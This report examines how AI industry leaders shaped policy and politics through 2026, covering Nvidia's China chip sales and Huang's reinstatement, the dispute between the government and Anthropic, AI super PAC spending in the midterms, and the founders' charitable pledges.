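Nvidia's permission to sell H200 chips to China produced little revenue for months. By July 2026 the US government had licensed a wider group of buyers, but deliveries remained negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China*). In August China admitted the first H200s, which went to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most reportedly had to stay outside the Chinese mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*).

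Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in one quarter. A 25% share for the US government would be about $600 million. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips, although it still had American approval (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). So as of early December 2026, Nvidia is not selling these chips to China, after Huang spent a year and a half trying to sell them there.

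The government has meanwhile tightened other rules. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting remote access, which took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that this could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. That is more than four times what a year of Chinese sales at the autumn rate would have brought in, although Nvidia expects demand for newer chips to make up the loss.

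The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) offers two explanations for the rule. Trump was leaving for a meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, and he often threatens or punishes Beijing before such meetings. Lutnick's department was also under pressure after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. Both are better explanations than Huang's resignation four days before the rule appeared, because officials can hardly have drafted something so detailed in that time.

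### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. On 17 November the chair of Nvidia's board, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did not intend to bring him back. Six days later the board voted unanimously to reinstate him (Stanciuc 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*). Nvidia announced that its directors had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and were therefore confident that his return posed no national security risk.

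Trump claimed the credit, telling CNBC, "I convinced them. I made the deal" (ABC News, *'I made the deal'*, 2026). He had spoken to board members "directly and indirectly". *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that the president dialled into a board meeting that weekend, but Trump would say only that he was "represented" there. Huang later told senators that Trump had called him twice during his absence, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board.

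The directors had other reasons to change their minds. Nvidia's shares had plunged, and Elon Musk and many technology founders were calling for Huang's return. The shares rose 31.5% on the day he came back, adding nearly $1 trillion to the company's value, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026). Investors might have forced the reversal without Washington's help. But shareholders couldn't tell the board whether Huang was a security risk, and the board cited only the government on that question. Trump's intervention was therefore probably important, even if he overstates it.

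Trump also had money at stake. *'Totally involved'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Trump held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia shares at the end of 2025, and Reuters calculated a similar range. The White House says outside advisers manage these investments without his direction, and his disclosures contain no evidence to the contrary. Richard Painter, chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, objects that a president with such holdings may favour policies that raise their value.

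The president's help did not extend to export policy. On the day Huang returned, Washington put the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of China's Alibaba on its trade blacklist, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) reports. In his post welcoming Huang back, Trump (2026) told Nvidia to continue investigating whether it had complied with export controls.

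Huang's standing with the president has earned him little in Congress. At the hearing on 3 December he defended selling older chips to China if the government allows it. The Republican senator Katie Britt called this position "totally unacceptable", and the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused him of risking national security for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Lawmakers are promoting a Chip Security Act to stop buyers from diverting chips to China. *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new Democratic majorities to seek tighter limits than the White House wants. Investigations by the board and by Congress continue. The securities regulator has also opened a civil inquiry into Nvidia's disclosures, according to a *Wall Street Journal*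 report cited in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026). A Justice Department official told *Newsweek* that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

### Stargate, Palantir and appointments

On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, Trump announced Stargate at the White House with Larry Ellison of Oracle, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The three promised to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, $100 billion of it immediately. Musk, then a presidential adviser, wrote that they did not have the money.

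Builders had already started work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, in 2024. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that part of the Abilene site was running and named five more sites. It put the total at nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors, and more than $400 billion of investment over three years, most of which was still only planned. The money comes from lenders, investors and Oracle, which builds data centres and charges OpenAI to use them. The federal government did not finance the project. Trump offered the three men publicity and help with electricity supply. In July 2025 he also ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, but that benefits the whole industry.

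In August 2025 the US Army combined 75 of its contracts and related agreements with Alex Karp's Palantir into one, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, though the Army need not spend that much. Palantir's revenue from the US government grew by about 55% in 2025, to nearly $1.9 billion. Former Palantir employees hold senior posts under Trump, among them Gregory Barbaccia, the federal government's chief information officer. But the company also won large military contracts under Biden, including one for $480 million in May 2024 for Maven, a system that uses AI to find targets. The growth since then could reflect good connections, a product that the armed forces already relied on, or greater demand for military AI.

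Appointments may matter more than single meetings, because an official takes part in many decisions. Michael Kratsios went from Alexandr Wang's Scale AI to lead the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to become a White House adviser on AI. Kratsios's office helped write the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for fewer rules and faster construction, much as the investors had asked. But this is weak evidence that Scale gained influence through Kratsios, because he had been the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, before he joined Scale, so Trump already knew him and his views.

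The voluntary safety accord of September 2026 came out of this kind of direct contact. The signing also promoted the expansion of data centres, and the six companies avoided the legal duties that Amodei wants. But they signed only after Amodei's call for a slowdown and a public argument about AI risk, so the accord may have been a concession to that pressure as well as a way to avoid legislation.

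### The government's actions against Anthropic

Access can quickly turn into conflict, as it did for Anthropic. The Defense Department gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The department wanted to be free to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. This label can bar military contractors from using a company's products in their defence work, and officials had previously reserved it for companies with links to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours.

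Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California blocked the measures in March. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation under a different law. The department had a serious argument, since a government may reasonably object to a supplier deciding which lawful operations its armed forces can carry out. But it could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. Labelling an American company a security risk went well beyond that and looks more like punishment.

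On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. Amodei had spent years urging the government to use such controls against China. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that OpenAI also limited a release, though in response to a government request rather than an order.

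### Chinese founders and the state

In China the leadership decides which founders to hear. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model, Liang Wenfeng attended a meeting where Premier Li Qiang asked experts and business people to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report. On 17 February Xi Jinping received Liang and other entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Ren Zhengfei of Huawei and Jack Ma of Alibaba. Ma had largely disappeared from public life after criticising financial regulators in 2020, and the invitation was a sign that the state had accepted him again.

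There is no public record of Liang changing a policy at either meeting, and the attention brought limits on DeepSeek. In March 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely because the company held their passports. In August the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's. The training runs failed repeatedly, so the company went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model, which delayed the release. An American founder could have refused such advice more easily, though Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department suggests that refusing the government can hurt a company there too.

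Chen Tianshi of the chip maker Cambricon has gained far more from government decisions than Liang has. The United States blacklisted Cambricon in December 2022, which made it harder for the company to get its chips made abroad. But American export controls kept Nvidia's best chips from Chinese customers, and Beijing then discouraged purchases of its weaker ones. In November 2025 Reuters reported that China had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips.

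Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than 40 times what it had been a year earlier. That August its shares briefly became the most expensive on the mainland market, ahead of the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai. Chen did not need to persuade either government, since each was pursuing its own security policy. But Chinese officials decide case by case how many Nvidia chips to let in, and letting in more would bring back his strongest competitor.

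## How they spend on elections and giving, and what it achieved

AI billionaires can also try to influence who makes AI policy by spending on elections. In the 2026 US midterm elections, two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First, did most of the campaigning over AI, and there is little evidence that their money changed who won. AI billionaires have promised far more to charity than they have spent on elections, but they have yet to hand over most of it.

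### The two networks and their donors

Leading the Future campaigns for light regulation of AI. It launched in August 2025 as a network of super PACs, which may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Its Think Big arm supports Democrats, and its American Mission arm supports Republicans. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported that the network had raised more than $75 million by June, so these four donors have supplied most of its money.

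The network copies Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who want to regulate the industry and rewarding friendly ones in both parties. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

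Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to support candidates who want binding rules. Its three super PACs belong to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) non-profit that may do political work and need not always name its donors. Campaigning for candidates cannot be its main activity, which usually means it must spend less than half of its money on it. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

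Anthropic has given Public First Action $20 million twice, in February and July 2026, and the group may not spend either gift on elections. Anthropic (2026) did not mention this limit when it announced the first gift, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the gift as money for candidates. Transformer, a news site about AI policy, made the limit public in April in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, after asking whether the gift complied with a law that forbids government contractors to make political contributions. When Anthropic (2026) announced the second gift, it said that neither gift could be used to influence any federal, state or local election.

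Anthropic's gifts can still affect elections indirectly. If the company pays for public education about AI, other donors' money can go to campaigns instead. An advertisement can also help a politician without telling anyone how to vote. Public First Action ran one that praised the New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards".

Anthropic's executives and staff can give their own money to campaigns. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million in May to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it for or against candidates, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in the writer Molly White's spending tracker, lists almost $2.2 million from five other Anthropic employees. Nearly all of it arrived between 8 and 11 June, two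 weeks before the network's most important race.

Some AI billionaires also gave to groups with no particular AI agenda. Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, and was its largest donor of 2025, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). The gift may have improved OpenAI's standing with the White House, but it is harder to connect to any one AI policy than a gift to Leading the Future. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown gave $250,000 to a Republican super PAC for Senate races, according to *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026). Elon Musk gave far more, at least $276 million for Republicans between July and mid-October, which is over three times what all AI super PACs spent on congressional races in the whole campaign (Shultz, *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes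 Conservative Rebrand*, 2026).

### The New York primary

The networks fought each other directly in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, on 23 June 2026. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on the safety of frontier models. Published figures for spending on his behalf range from about $13 million to $19 million. The highest comes from Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* gives an early count.

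| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 June | $5.5m | $4.2m | All AI super PACs, 19 days before the vote |
| Citation Needed | $13.2m | – | Public First only |
| Stan | About $15m | More than $8.1m | The two networks |
| Rogelberg | $19m | $8m | All AI super PACs |

The totals differ mainly because they cover different groups. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, the sum of Citation Needed's $13.2 million for Public First and the $8.1 million from Leading the Future. Rogelberg's $27 million also includes committees outside the networks, such as You Can Push Back, which the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds. The date also matters, because nearly two-thirds of that $27 million appeared after 4 June. Neither difference explains Stan's $15 million for Public First, which may include late filings or an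 allied group.

The money for advertising in the race came from executives, employees, investors and other donors, some of whom Public First Action does not have to name. Anthropic's gift could not be spent on the advertising, and OpenAI did not fund Leading the Future as a company, so "proxy war" describes the race only loosely.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and afterwards he promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future had at most helped to defeat a critic, and it had not kept his policies out of Congress. Public First had spent more than half of its reported money on Bores.

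The $8 million may have contributed little even to Bores's defeat. Lasher was the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had supported him with $10 million. Bores thinks the attacks "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wants them to expect an expensive fight if they regulate AI without the industry's agreement, while Public First wants them to expect help. If a lawmaker quietly dropped a bill after watching the Bores race, that would be a success for Leading the Future, but it wouldn't show up in election results.

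### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole campaign, including primaries, according to White's tracker. Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge found that, until late October, just 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of the campaign finance watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public dislikes data centres.

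Leading the Future spent heavily on only one competitive race, and its candidate lost. Stan reports that its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for a Senate seat in South Carolina. The Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", won. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the spending at nearly $4.1 million, perhaps because she wrote a day earlier and some filings were still missing.

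White's $250 million figure includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry. She found that candidates backed by crypto or AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with results. But crypto groups spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone, where White records no spending by AI groups. By her figures, AI money in the nine lost races totaled only about $7 million, more than half of it in South Carolina. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group that belongs to neither network, spent about $2 million of the rest backing losing Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas.

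Public First did better than Leading the Future. In the competitive races that White could report the morning after the vote, it backed the winning side twice and the losing side once. It spent $600,000 opposing Gabe Evans, the Republican incumbent in Colorado's 8th district, who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel. It also spent $263,000 supporting Nebraska's Republican senator, Pete Ricketts, in his primary, and he kept his seat. In Alabama's 2nd district, it spent $960,000 helping the Republican Rhett Marques win his primary, but he lost in November. Stan reports that Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". That fairly describes Leading the Future's results, but most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost.

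Win rates are a poor measure of what such groups achieve. A committee can report 90% success without changing any result if it gives small sums to 90 near-certain winners and loses ten close races. Crypto's Fairshake reported 86 wins from 93 races. White (2026) checked these races in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* and found that Fairshake won all 74 where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had gone to losers. Giving to safe candidates still helps the donor, because it rewards people who will almost certainly sit in Congress and may later take the donor's calls.

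A win in a close race would not prove that money decided it. Candidates who spend more usually win (Fortune, 2026), but donors also prefer candidates who are likely to win. In November the Democrats gained so many seats that many Republicans would have lost whatever AI groups did, and Democrats had this advantage whether or not Public First supported them. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide many votes outside local races and ballot measures. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

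Hashim expects members of Congress to worry less about the industry's money after South Carolina and to pass a stronger AI bill in early 2027. If so, the clearest effect of Leading the Future's spending may be to make politicians fear it less. The bill would still need Trump's signature, and the network has just over $20 million left for another attempt.

### How Brockman withdrew

Leading the Future announced that the Brockmans would give it $50 million in all, and told *The New York Times* in February 2026 that the remaining $25 million would arrive by the end of March. It never arrived (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

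OpenAI employees had criticised the first gift as an attempt by their leaders to block regulation. In a May interview Brockman called the gift personal and said he did not agree with all the network's spending. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed staff a draft of a blog post on the company's political activity. The published post stated that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Ten days after it appeared, Brockman wrote to staff that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public learned of the message only at the end of September.

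Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credits pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's decision. His message supports the claim of inside pressure, since he gave the effect on colleagues as his concern. A group of employees also pooled more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, but they announced it in July, after he had told staff of his decision. The episode suggests that an AI billionaire's employees can restrain his political spending in a way that voters cannot, because the company would find them hard to replace. In October, before the election results were known, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

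### What the founders have promised to charity

Anthropic's seven founders held shares worth about $163 billion at the close of the first day of trading, so their pledge to give away 80% was worth about $130 billion. It was worth nearly $80 billion at the valuation trackers used in October, and more than $150 billion at the price on the morning of 4 December. For comparison, the Gates Foundation had an endowment of about $77 billion at the end of 2024.

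The founders have set no public deadline for this non-binding pledge, and they cannot sell most of their shares until November 2027. Amodei has transferred about 2% of the shares he would otherwise hold to a donor-advised fund, the only irrevocable step shown in Anthropic's prospectus. Donors cannot take money back from such a fund, but American law sets no deadline for the fund to pass it on to working charities.

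The founders have also said little about where the money will go. Amodei repeated the pledge in his January 2026 essay without naming recipients, though he praised the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV, for saving lives in poor countries. He added that Anthropic's employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match their gifts.

The pledge would reduce the founders' wealth much more than their power, because they can give their shares away without losing control of Anthropic. The company's October filing set up a single special share, held by the founders through a joint company, that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters however few ordinary shares they own. This removes one reason to delay giving, since founders of ordinary companies lose votes with every share they give away. The Anthropic founders lose this control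 if fewer than three of them remain in the joint company for 90 days. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock.

Other AI billionaires have made smaller or vaguer commitments. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and his wife, Lori, have given $50 million to Oregon State University, where they met, and $30 million to Stanford. In December 2024 *The New York Times* reported that most of their foundation's recent donations had gone to the couple's own donor-advised fund. A private foundation must generally pay out about 5% of its assets each year, and a transfer to such a fund counts towards that minimum even if no working charity has received any of the money.

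Altman signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by wealthy people to give away most of their fortunes, in May 2024. He had earlier put about $14 million into a study that paid 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, partly because he expects AI to make such payments necessary. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours less per week than a comparison group. The OpenAI Foundation promised $25 billion in October 2025 for health research and protection against AI's risks, but that money comes from its stake in OpenAI, not from Altman.

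Larry Ellison of Oracle joined the Giving Pledge in 2010 and said he would give away at least 95% of his wealth. He now puts much of his effort into the Ellison Institute of Technology in Oxford, which works on medicine, food and AI. The institute is a for-profit company, so money he spends there may benefit the public without being a gift.

### When AI money pays for AI's critics

The groups that test AI models, study their risks and campaign for laws depend heavily on donations. Philanthropists spent perhaps $100 million to $200 million on AI safety in 2024. One percent of the Anthropic founders' pledge would be $1.3 billion, so even a small share of the pledge could make the founders the main funders of organisations that are supposed to judge Anthropic. A charity that hopes for a grant may also soften a report without being asked.

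Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were early investors in Anthropic and are among the largest funders of AI safety work. Defenders of this funding say that governments and universities long paid for very little of the research, so refusing the money would have meant fewer critics. They can also point to recipients who criticise companies their funders have invested in. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, graded the leading AI companies on safety in 2025 and gave none of them better than a C+. Transformer's publisher has taken grants from the Moskovitz-funded Coefficient Giving, yet Transformer revealed the limits on Anthropic's first gift.

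Those examples show that funding does not always silence recipients, although Anthropic did get the highest grade in the institute's ranking. The examples do not rule out subtler effects, such as research that nobody proposes because it might annoy a donor. Some evaluators, including METR, which measures what AI models can do, reduce the risk by refusing payment from companies for evaluating their models. Grants from the founders' personal fortunes would be harder to track, because donor-advised funds do not have to disclose which donor recommended each grant.
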